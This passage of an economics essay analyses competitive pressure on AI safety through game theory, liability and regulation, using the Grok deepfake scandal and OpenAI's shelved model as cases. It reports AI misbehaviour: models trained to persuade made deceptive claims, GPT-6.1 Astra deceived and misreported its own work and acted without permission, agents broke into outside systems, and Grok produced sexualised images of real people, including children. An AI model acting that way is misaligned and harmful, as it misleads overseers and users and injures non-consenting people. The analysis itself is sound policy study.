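If B tests longer, A earns 14 by releasing early and 10 by testing longer too. If B releases early, A earns 7 by also releasing early and 4 by testing longer. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested longer. This can happen even if neither developer is reckless or mistaken about the risks.

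Now suppose that a developer has to pay a fine if it releases early.

| Fine | Rival tests: release early or test | Rival releases early: release early or test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 or 10 | 5 or 4 | Both release early |
| 3.5 | 10.5 or 10 | 3.5 or 4 | One releases early, one tests |
| 5 | 9 or 10 | 2 or 4 | Both test |

A fine below 3 affects developers' profits but not their choices, while a fine above 4 makes testing the better choice in every case. These figures are expected fines, so if regulators catch only one early release in ten, the actual fine must exceed 40 to have that second effect.

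Lost sales can have the same effect. If a developer that releases early would lose customers worth more than 4 to a rival that tested, both developers will test. But this works only while there is a careful rival. If both have released early, customers gain no safety by switching, and the sales each developer loses to the other roughly cancel out. The threatened loss also has to be large, and OpenAI's business customers did not visibly leave after the Hugging Face break-in.

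Developers release models repeatedly, which gives them another reason not to release early. Suppose each of two developers tests its models until the other releases one early, and from then on always releases early too. The first to release early then gains 4 now and loses 3 in every later round. With these numbers, testing is worthwhile if a dollar of profit from the next release is worth at least 57 cents today. That may well be true of two established companies. It is less likely if one of them is running out of money, or if both believe that whoever wins this round will also win the later ones.

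OpenAI has put something like the bottom row of the first table in writing. Its April 2025 safety framework said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements", though only after some checks, according to the wording reproduced by AiNews. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause is at least candid, since a company in OpenAI's position would be foolish to promise to accept 4 when it could have 7. It also means that one careless developer could lower the standards of a careful one. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards.

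### Training a model to win customers

In the game, a developer who skips safety does so knowingly. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied whether competition could make a model less honest without anyone intending it.

The researchers used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, each with 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon listings, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies. For each product, each model wrote two pitches, the audience chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winning pitch. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each pitch.

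The researchers then had each trained model compete with its untrained original on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and used GPT-4o to check the results for false or harmful content. They reported that a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The models did this even though their instructions told them to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the listing hadn't mentioned silicone. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

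The 6.3% "sales gain" means that simulated buyers preferred the trained Llama's pitch 56.3% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. It doesn't measure actual purchases. One version of the training produced this gain and raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%, while another produced a sales gain of 5.9% and raised deceptive marketing by 14.0%.

The 14.0% increase in misleading pitches is small in absolute terms, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. It is also uncertain, because GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times and the whole increase comes from one of those rounds. In the other two, it found the same rate, 2.54%, before and after training.

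The disinformation result is much firmer. Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, and all three rounds of checking agreed closely. But Llama's rate on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, while its engagement rose, so a model can sometimes learn to win an audience without becoming less accurate. Across both models and all the types of harm that El and Zou measured, the harm increased in nine out of ten comparisons. When they repeated the experiment with an audience defined by facts such as age and income instead of biographies, deceptive marketing still rose by 18% on average, but the average rise in social media disinformation shrank from 71% to 9%.

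This simulation shows that choosing whatever persuades people can be enough to produce some false claims that nobody asked for, which resembles what happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings. The persuasion also worked somewhat on human participants, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

El and Zou's simulation cannot show how often models would invent claims in a real market, because the simulated buyers never received the product. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented claims. A customer who orders a silicone watch case and gets a hard plastic one can return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, and the seller may then train its model differently. This correction works better for watch cases than for a false death toll, which most readers will never check.

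### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI, a leading developer, dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after it did badly in alignment tests, which measure whether a system does what people intend. This is the opposite of what the second prediction implies. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

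Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive for OpenAI. The model was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, and news of the decision came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for these customers. The Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, called the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

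It was also part of a wider slowdown. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in August and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company's new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". This is good evidence against the strong form of the second prediction, in which a developer under competitive pressure always releases as soon as it can.

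OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weaker evidence that competition caused its caution. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, and a business paying for an AI agent will soon notice if the agent claims to have finished work it hasn't. In Tsoy's terms, b is well above zero for this fault. So OpenAI may have held the model back partly because customers would have disliked it. That would support the first prediction, but only for faults that customers can see.

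OpenAI also had reasons to delay the model that had little to do with customers. Since the Hugging Face break-in, the United Nations and the Australian government had found that OpenAI agents had got into their websites too. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) pointed out that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure to account for misuse of its models. A developer that expects new rules or lawsuits has a reason to be careful even if it loses no customers.

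A shortage of computing power may also have mattered. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that earlier in September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it was short of capacity. A company short of computing power gives up less by slowing down, because it can use some of the freed computers to serve existing customers.

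Outsiders may also never learn that a company cut a test from six weeks to two, whereas newspapers report it when a company shelves a model. One well-publicised act of restraint is therefore little evidence of how often developers cut back on safety.

OpenAI's leaders describe incentives much like those in the game. In a proposal for industry-wide limits on advanced AI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, acknowledged that pausing training in September had hurt the company competitively. They argued for common standards so that developers who put safety first would not fall behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They have an interest in making their restraint look like a sacrifice, but if customers reliably rewarded caution, a careful developer would have less need for such standards.

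### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

The two developers in the game could raise their profits from 7 each to 10 by agreeing to test longer. But in the United States, agreements between competitors to hold back their products may be illegal.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together while safety measures caught up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California and asked to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) described their case for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

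The subscribers argue that the companies agreed that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", and that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They say the law forbids rivals from deciding together that "competition is too dangerous", in the words quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, but they do not object to any company slowing down on its own.

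The complaint also cites a statement that senior employees at several leading developers signed in July. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research. The subscribers use the statement as evidence that the companies were already coordinating. It is also evidence for the second prediction. The signers were in a position to know, although they were arguing for a policy.

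A court would have to decide whether four executives who publicly supported an idea had made an agreement. But the subscribers' economic argument deserves serious attention. The table of the two developers' profits would look the same if "test longer" were replaced with "charge high prices". Two companies that fix prices also move from 7 each to 10 each, and their customers pay for it. So showing that developers would gain from an agreement doesn't show that anyone else would. The case for letting them agree rests on the harm that longer testing prevents, and much of that harm would fall on people whose losses aren't in the table.

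Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem. He wrote that the government need not take part in talks between developers, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but, unlike Amodei, said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026).

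The two positions fit different kinds of safety work. A developer can write a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that a planned step is safe) before a training run without its rivals' consent, and OpenAI says it now does so. A developer can also hire independent auditors without that consent, an idea Altman said excited him, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. But a promise to delay a release if rivals do too needs an agreement, and so does any arrangement for checking that they have kept it.

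Restraint is possible in a repeated game because developers who can see their rivals' progress can tell whether anyone has stopped holding back. Altman and Brockman suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has published its own progress on it. But OpenAI regards the figures as commercially sensitive, and antitrust authorities are usually suspicious of competitors who exchange sensitive information to coordinate their pace.

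A government could avoid the problem by setting the standard itself. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces safety spending, and it increases spending when the minimum is above what the market would have chosen, though a very strict minimum could drive the developer out of business. In the two-developer game, a public fine above 4 produces the same result as a private agreement, so the companies would have no need to collude. The subscribers say they do not object to developers asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. When they sued, however, Trump had just rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

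## Harm to people who are not customers

A plumber stabbed by a homeowner's robot can't punish the manufacturer by changing brands, because he never bought the robot. Hugging Face was in the same position when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, points out that users can switch providers or stop using AI, while strangers can do neither. He therefore expects companies to spend too little on protecting strangers unless the law makes them pay for the harm.

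Customers sometimes punish a company on someone else's behalf. Most of the people who deleted ChatGPT in February 2026 over OpenAI's military agreement had lost nothing from it themselves. But this protection depends on customers hearing about the harm and caring enough to give up something they like, and it is weakest when they want the thing that does the harm.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, treats such harm as a market failure, in which a company pays less to develop a product than the product costs society. According to the report, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly over many people, delayed or hard to trace.

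Those features can also weaken the market's protection of customers, as they do with chatbots that flatter their users. Not being a customer is a separate problem. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of intimate imagery made without the consent of the person shown, who suffers psychological and social harm that never appears in the developer's accounts. This harm can be concentrated, immediate and easy to trace, as when an image humiliates one identifiable woman within minutes and everyone knows which tool produced it, but she still has no purchase to withdraw.

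### Paying the company to stop

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase questioned whether governments need to correct external costs. He argued that the person who suffers the harm can bargain with whoever causes it. If bargaining costs nothing, the two will settle on the arrangement worth most to them together, whichever of them the law favours.

Suppose a company's delivery drones pass over a single house. The noise costs the owner $500 a year, and another route would cost the company $300. If the law gives the owner a right to quiet, the company will change its route, since he would want at least $500 to put up with the noise. If the law lets the company fly where it likes, the owner can offer it $400 to go another way, and it will accept. The drones change route in both cases, and the law only determines who pays for the change.

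Coase knew that bargaining is expensive in practice, and much of his article deals with the consequences. Suppose the drones pass over 1,000 houses and cost each owner $5, or $5,000 in total, and the company could avoid the noise for $300. If the company has the right to fly, the owners would gain by jointly paying it to change its route. But an owner who contributes nothing gets the same quiet as the neighbours who pay, and few people would spend an evening collecting money to save $5, so the company will probably keep flying. If the owners have a right to quiet, the company will change its route, because that is cheaper than buying the consent of 1,000 people. So when bargaining is expensive, the law affects how much harm there is as well as who pays for it.

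To bargain with a company, people also have to know that they are going to be hurt. A stranger could use an AI tool to make a fake nude image of any woman with a photograph online, but she can't tell in advance whether it will happen to her, and she can't negotiate with every company that offers such a tool. If the stranger keeps the image to himself, she may never find out. Even if she could make a bargain, it would be a bad one, because a company paid to leave people alone has a reason to threaten more of them.

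### The images made with Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI, renamed SpaceXAI in 2026, makes the chatbot Grok. Grok has an account on X, the social network Musk also controls. Users could ask the account to alter a photograph of a real person, and it would post the result for anyone to see.

On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of these images showed women in a sexualised way. They ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to detect women and one to classify whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand.

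The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, also counted images of men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children. The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so from sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

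Neither estimate shows how many people had agreed to the pictures. The Center counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, and some users may have altered photographs of themselves or asked for images of people who don't exist. Even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not agreed, that would be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023.

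Some of the women were influencers, musicians or actresses, and others were ordinary users of X. Only 6% of the images that AI Forensics (2026), a nonprofit in Paris, collected up to 2 January showed public figures. As users, many of the victims were customers of X in a loose sense, but this did little to help them. A woman who closed her account in protest could still appear in other people's posts, and she would be less likely to see them.

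Grok gained users in the same weeks. Its share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to figures in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* estimated that people downloaded the app 7 million times from Apple's store in January, which put it in the top ten there for the first time. X's head of product said on 6 January that engagement was the highest in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. In February an xAI executive told staff that Grok had made 6 billion images in 30 days, six times the number he cited for Google.

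The undressing images may explain only some of this growth. Grok's market share had already risen from 1.9% to 14% between January and December 2025, and an analyst interviewed by Reuters thought X's promotion of the chatbot was the main reason. However, Kantrowitz (2026), the journalist who first reported the data, noted that downloads surged just as news of the images broke.

Monthly downloads of Grok later fell, from over 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. Social Media Today suggested that people had lost interest when X limited some of Grok's functions to paying users. If so, xAI lost customers because of the safety measure. Disgust may also have contributed, although it would have had to set in after the worst of the scandal.

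Competition can reward a company for enabling harm when the customer wants that harm. WXXI News' *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that a man used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one childhood photograph of his stepdaughter. Her lawyer says investigators told her he had chosen Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other models. If that is right, Grok's maker won a user from its competitors because its model complied more readily with his requests.

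xAI had little commercial reason to prevent any of this, and it seems to have spent little on doing so. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. X has to assess the risks of its services for the European Union every year, and none of its three reports mentioned Grok.

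### Who brought about the restrictions

xAI and X did restrict Grok, starting within about ten days of Musk's bikini picture. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, connects some of the changes with its own talks with the company, but several others were applying pressure at the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X |
| 8 January | X limits image-making by Grok's account to paying users |
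| 10–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok, and Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation, and X says Grok's account will no longer put real people in revealing clothing |
| By 30 January | Apple rejects an update to the Grok app, and xAI makes further changes |
| 26 March | A Dutch court orders xAI and X to stop the images in the Netherlands |

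Advertisers are also customers of X. Popular Information's *These companies advertised on X as Grok produced sexualized images of kids* found that Burger King, ESPN, State Farm and T-Mobile were among those that ran advertisements on X while Grok was producing the images, though most brands don't want to appear beside pictures of undressed children. In the same month, X's head of advertising claimed in Digiday's *‘More focused on advertising than ever before’* that 97 of the top 100 advertisers had come back after leaving in protest at Musk's takeover.

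Some advertisers had reason to fear leaving X again. In 2024 Musk sued an advertisers' federation and several brands over what he called an illegal conspiracy to boycott X, and The Media Leader's *Inside the Grok CSAM scandal* (2026) reports that he later threatened to sue more of them. X loses little revenue when one advertiser leaves, but advertisers that leave together may have to defend themselves against a charge of collusion, like the developers who said in September that they would slow down.

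Apple had more influence. Three senators urged it and Google to remove both X and Grok from their app stores. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes a letter of 30 January in which Apple told the senators that it had found both apps in breach of its rules and had demanded a plan for moderating content. Apple decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not. It then rejected a new version of Grok and warned that it could remove the app, according to MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Apple let Grok stay after more changes were made to the app.

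A defender of markets could fairly count this as a success, since Apple is a private company that wants people to trust its store. But its customers were downloading Grok in larger numbers than ever, so customer demand wasn't pushing Apple to remove it. Apple also faced political pressure. The senators' letter, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office in *Wyden, Markey and Luján Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, warned that inaction would undermine Apple's claims, "in public and in court", that its store is safer than downloading apps directly. The fix was also incomplete, as Reuters found in February that the Grok chatbot would still make near-nude images of real people, though Grok's account on X no longer did.

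Governments probably did the most to get xAI to restrict Grok. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok after xAI promised or introduced safeguards. Ofcom says xAI restricted the standalone Grok service "following engagement" with it, even though gaps in British law kept Ofcom from investigating the making of images on that service. Ofcom has an interest in describing its talks as effective, and nobody outside xAI can tell how much each source of pressure contributed. But xAI introduced the first restriction after regulators had contacted it, when sales gave it no reason to act.

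The governments got these changes without reaching a final decision against the company. In October Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. The European Commission's investigation was still open at the start of December, when a European ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban will achieve more than vigorous enforcement of the rules Europe already had.

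The Dutch court acted too late to have caused the January restrictions. Offlimits, a nonprofit that works against online sexual abuse, sued after concluding that regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse, should not pay for what malicious users did, and had already tightened its safeguards (Cyprus Mail, 2026, *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images*), but the court doubted that the safeguards worked.

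The court set a penalty of €100,000 a day, capped at €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The cap is about 1/20,000 of the $250 billion at which SpaceX had valued xAI in February. The court also barred the companies from offering Grok on X while they were in breach, which could cost them much more than the penalty.

Suing is also hard for people depicted in deepfakes. Women who brought a proposed class action against xAI in California had to ask the judge to let them keep their names secret. The judge agreed that their fears of retaliation were reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. xAI then tried and failed to have the case paused or moved to Texas (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

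Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who says that Grok made explicit images of her, sued in New York. xAI sued her in return, arguing that its terms of service did not allow her to sue there, and in October a judge in Texas let xAI's case continue, according to Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*. St. Clair was a customer, but this did not protect her from the images, and xAI relied on it in its suit against her.

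### Losing a job to a chatbot

A call centre worker who loses her job to a chatbot also had no say in the developer's sale of it to her employer. But most economists put her loss in a different category from the harm done to the women in Grok's pictures, because it reaches her through prices. The chatbot lets her employer answer calls more cheaply, so her labour is worth less to the employer.

Suppose a company pays a call-center worker $12,000 a year and replaces her with a chatbot that costs $5,000 a year. She takes a shop job that pays $9,000, which is what her work is worth to the shop. She loses $3,000 a year and the company saves $7,000. The calls still get answered, so society is $4,000 a year better off. If the company has competitors, much of its saving will eventually reach customers as lower prices.

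In standard economics, this is not a market failure, because the company's saving includes the full $3,000 that the agent no longer earns. But when Grok generates an image that undresses a woman, nobody receives what she loses. Her humiliation is a true externality because xAI can leave that harm out of its decisions.

This reasoning relies on the textbook assumption that workers earn about what they could earn elsewhere, so nobody loses much by moving. Without that assumption, a company can profit from a replacement that makes society worse off. If the chatbot cost $10,000, the company would save $2,000 and still replace the agent, but she would still lose $3,000, leaving society $1,000 worse off. Workers who have to take a pay cut when they move don't fit the assumption well, although some may accept lower pay in return for better hours or quieter work. So some replacements may be wasteful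 as well as painful, but a pay cut alone doesn't show which ones.

Replacing a worker with AI can seriously harm her even if it makes society richer. Losing a quarter of her income matters more to a call centre agent than saving a few cents on a phone bill matters to each customer. She may also have built her life around the job, with a mortgage or children at a nearby school. A government could tax those who gain and help her, but call centres often serve customers abroad. If the savings go to a company in one country and the lost wages were earned in another, no single government can easily transfer money from the company to the worker.

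When companies replace human agents with chatbots, customers won't correct the harm to those workers by switching companies. Those who dislike chatbots may pay extra to speak to a person, and that will save some jobs, but everyone else gets cheaper service because the company no longer employs the agent. Competition speeds up the replacement, since a company that keeps its human agents has higher costs than a rival that doesn't.

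The agent can't usually sue either. The law may entitle her to notice or severance pay, but it doesn't generally let anyone stop an employer from buying a cheaper alternative, just as it doesn't let a bakery claim damages from a new competitor for taking its customers. Strict liability wouldn't help her, because she would still need an injury that the law recognises. Her protection has to come from unemployment insurance, retraining or other public policy.

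### Harm to what everyone shares

Some harms fall on things that nobody owns. Courts, newspapers and voters can use a recording as evidence only because people generally trust recordings. Everyone benefits from that trust, and nobody can be excluded from it or sell their share. Like clean air, it is what economists call a public good.

In a hypothetical case, a tenant records her landlord threatening her, and the landlord says that AI made the recording. Ten years ago the judge would have dismissed that claim, but he has since seen many convincing fakes and isn't sure, so she loses her case. She can't name a company that caused her loss, because the fakes that made the judge suspicious came from many different tools and had nothing to do with her landlord. The harm is diffuse, delayed and impossible to trace, which exactly fits the account in the *International AI Safety Report*.

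Most people lose far less than she does. A reader who believed the inflated death toll in El and Zou's experiment would have lost almost nothing. If a widely shared fake does 20 cents of damage to each of 10 million people, the total is $2 million, but no one would sue over 20 cents. A class action can combine small claims, but each person would still need an injury that the law recognises, and a general loss of confidence in what one sees is unlikely to qualify.

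The market can supply part of a remedy. A newspaper can compete on its reputation for checking pictures, and a camera maker can sell cameras that attach a digital signature to each photograph. These help, but the people who need to be believed bear the cost, while whoever made the fakes pays nothing. Judges might also trust a tenant's recording from an ordinary phone less once wealthier litigants can produce signed ones.

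American law allows a claim, called public nuisance, for injuries to the public as a whole. Governments usually bring it, and a private person generally has to show an injury different in kind from everyone else's. The five women suing SpaceXAI and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, have included a public nuisance claim. Their lawyer told WXXI News that the images are "a scourge on society" as well as a problem for her clients. To show a distinct injury, the women can point to pictures of themselves. Someone whose only loss is that she stopped posting photographs, for fear of what a stranger might do with them, would probably have to rely on a government to sue for her.

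## How liability is meant to make developers pay

People who are hurt by an AI product but aren't customers can't respond by no longer buying it, so they depend mostly on regulators and courts. A regulator can tell a developer what to do before anything goes wrong, while a court usually acts afterwards by making the developer pay damages. But the prospect of paying damages can change what the developer does beforehand.

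### How damages change a developer's choices

Suppose a new model has an 8% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Each round of safety testing costs $1.5 million and halves that chance.

| Rounds of testing | Cost of testing | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 8% | $8 million | $8 million |
| 1 | $1.5 million | 4% | $4 million | $5.5 million |
| 2 | $3 million | 2% | $2 million | $5 million |
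| 3 | $4.5 million | 1% | $1 million | $5.5 million |

Two rounds give the lowest total, because a third would cost $1.5 million and prevent only $1 million of expected harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) writes this total as x + p(x)L, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the size of the loss.

If nobody can sue and customers don't notice the risk, the developer pays only for testing, so it does none. Under strict liability, it pays for both testing and harm, so it chooses two rounds. Under negligence, a court would call one round careless, since a second would cost $1.5 million and prevent $2 million of expected harm. A developer that does two rounds pays $3 million for testing and owes no damages, while one that does a single round expects to pay $5.5 million in total. Both rules therefore lead to two rounds if courts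 make no mistakes.

As with the sensor on the household robot, the rules differ over who pays for the remaining risk, which is 2% after two rounds of testing. Suppose the developer would earn $4 million from the model before paying for tests. Under negligence, it makes a profit of $1 million and the victims bear $2 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, it would lose $1 million on average, so it does not release the model. That is the better outcome if nobody else gains from the release, but users often do, and much of the argument over strict liability is about how to count their gains.

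### Liability or regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether society should control a risk through liability or regulation.

1. Who knows more about the risk. If a company understands a danger and the cost of reducing it better than a regulator does, it makes sense to let the company decide and pay for the results. AI developers know far more about their unreleased models than any government, which is a point in favour of liability.
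2. Whether the injurer can pay. A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause will not take all of it into account. A large developer can pay for a stabbing by a household robot, but perhaps not for an attack that disables a country's hospitals.
3. Whether victims are likely to sue. People who don't know that a product hurt them won't sue, and neither will people who each lost 20 cents. This counts against relying on liability for flattering chatbots and for fakes that erode trust in recordings.
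4. Administrative cost. Courts do their work only after someone complains of harm, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful companies along with careless ones. But a lawsuit over a complicated technology can cost a great deal.

Shavell thought society was broadly right to leave most ordinary accidents to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. Under his tests, the answer for AI depends on the type of harm. Liability suits a defective robot arm better than it suits a dangerous model that could cause more harm than any company could pay for, even if the same developer made both.

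### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100 million, so the precaution is worth twice what it costs. But if the developer has only $2 billion to lose, its expected liability is $20 million, and it saves $30 million on average by skipping the precaution. The precaution saves the developer money only if it has more than $5 billion to lose.

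This is the judgment-proof problem. In Shavell's example, someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. He therefore takes too little care, and may take up an activity he would avoid if he had to pay for its full consequences. He also has less reason to buy insurance, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward losses he would not otherwise have to pay.

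Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence. Suppose the only available precaution costs $15 million and halves the 1% risk. Under strict liability, the developer with $2 billion wouldn't take it, because spending $15 million would only cut its expected liability from $20 million to $10 million. Under negligence it would, because the same $15 million would free it from liability altogether. With these numbers, strict liability induces a developer to take the precaution only if it has more than $3 billion in assets, and negligence only if it has more than $1.5 billion.

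In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan uses this point to defend negligence as the main rule for AI developers. He gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion and might cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety programme. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of harm | Cost plus expected harm | Cost plus expected payment under strict liability |
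|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would want the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to do more. It does if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because $50 million is less than $60 million. But if the court correctly required the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to choose the basic one and risk being found negligent, because it would otherwise spend $200 million to avoid an expected payment of at most $100 million. So on Ramakrishnan's numbers, negligence helps only if the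 court requires less safety than it should.

A developer that has already caused a ruinous harm may become even more reckless. Ramakrishnan explains that between the accident and the judgment, the developer expects to go bankrupt unless it makes a great deal of money quickly. It may then rush out another risky model, because a success would save the company and it has little left to lose if the model fails.

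The largest developers can pay for many harms short of catastrophe. SpaceX valued xAI at $250 billion, 25 times the harm in the $10 billion example, though a company's value can fall sharply after a disaster. A start-up or university laboratory that publishes a powerful model could be unable to pay damages for a much smaller harm.

### When nobody sues

A rich developer may also avoid paying because nobody sues it successfully. Suppose the developer has $50 billion, but the victims have only a 30% chance of tracing the harm to its model, suing and winning. Its expected liability is 1% × 30% × $10 billion, or $30 million, so it again skips the $50 million precaution.

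A court could correct for this by awarding more than the loss in the cases it does see. If the developer has a chance s of having to pay for a harm H, and the court multiplies damages by k, the developer will pay s × k × H on average. This equals H when k is 1/s. With a 30% chance, k is about 3.3 and the award is $33.3 billion. That raises the developer's expected liability to $100 million, and the developer takes the precaution. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson also justifies extra damages on the grounds that a harm may well occur without leading to any penalty.

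The multiplier has no effect if the developer can't pay more than the original award. A developer with $2 billion has an expected liability of $6 million whether the award is $10 billion or $33.3 billion. One with $10 billion could compensate every victim, but its expected liability is still $30 million under either award. With a 30% chance of paying, a developer needs about $16.7 billion before the $50 million precaution is worth its cost.

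Courts would also struggle to choose the right multiplier, because it depends on how many victims never sue, and courts don't see those cases. Larger awards would probably also lead more people to sue. If the chance of a successful suit rose from 30% to 60% while the multiplier stayed at 3.3, the developer would pay for about twice the harm it did.

### Whether lawsuits are worth their cost

Lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver these incentives. Polinsky and Shavell report that for each dollar victims of product accidents receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. They round this down to one dollar in their own calculations.

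These legal expenses also raise prices. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a widget that costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm on average to its owner. If each side's legal costs come to 40 cents per widget, the true cost to a buyer is $11.80. Someone who values the widget at $11.50 won't buy it, even though the widget and its accidents cost only $11.

Lawsuits might be worth their expense if they made products much safer, but Polinsky and Shavell found little evidence of this for the popular products that researchers have studied. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million fighting and paying claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but fatal accidents fell more slowly than before. In a later study, Randy Nelson and James Drews concluded that strict liability had increased the accident rate, because expensive new planes led people to keep flying old ones. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria,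 whooping cough and tetanus rose from about 2 a year to 217, but the vaccine became no safer. Its price rose twentyfold, and over a million fewer preschool children received it.

For widely sold products, Polinsky and Shavell therefore conclude that customers and regulators often provide enough pressure without lawsuits. They think the case for liability is stronger when a company harms strangers, such as fishermen whose waters it pollutes with oil.

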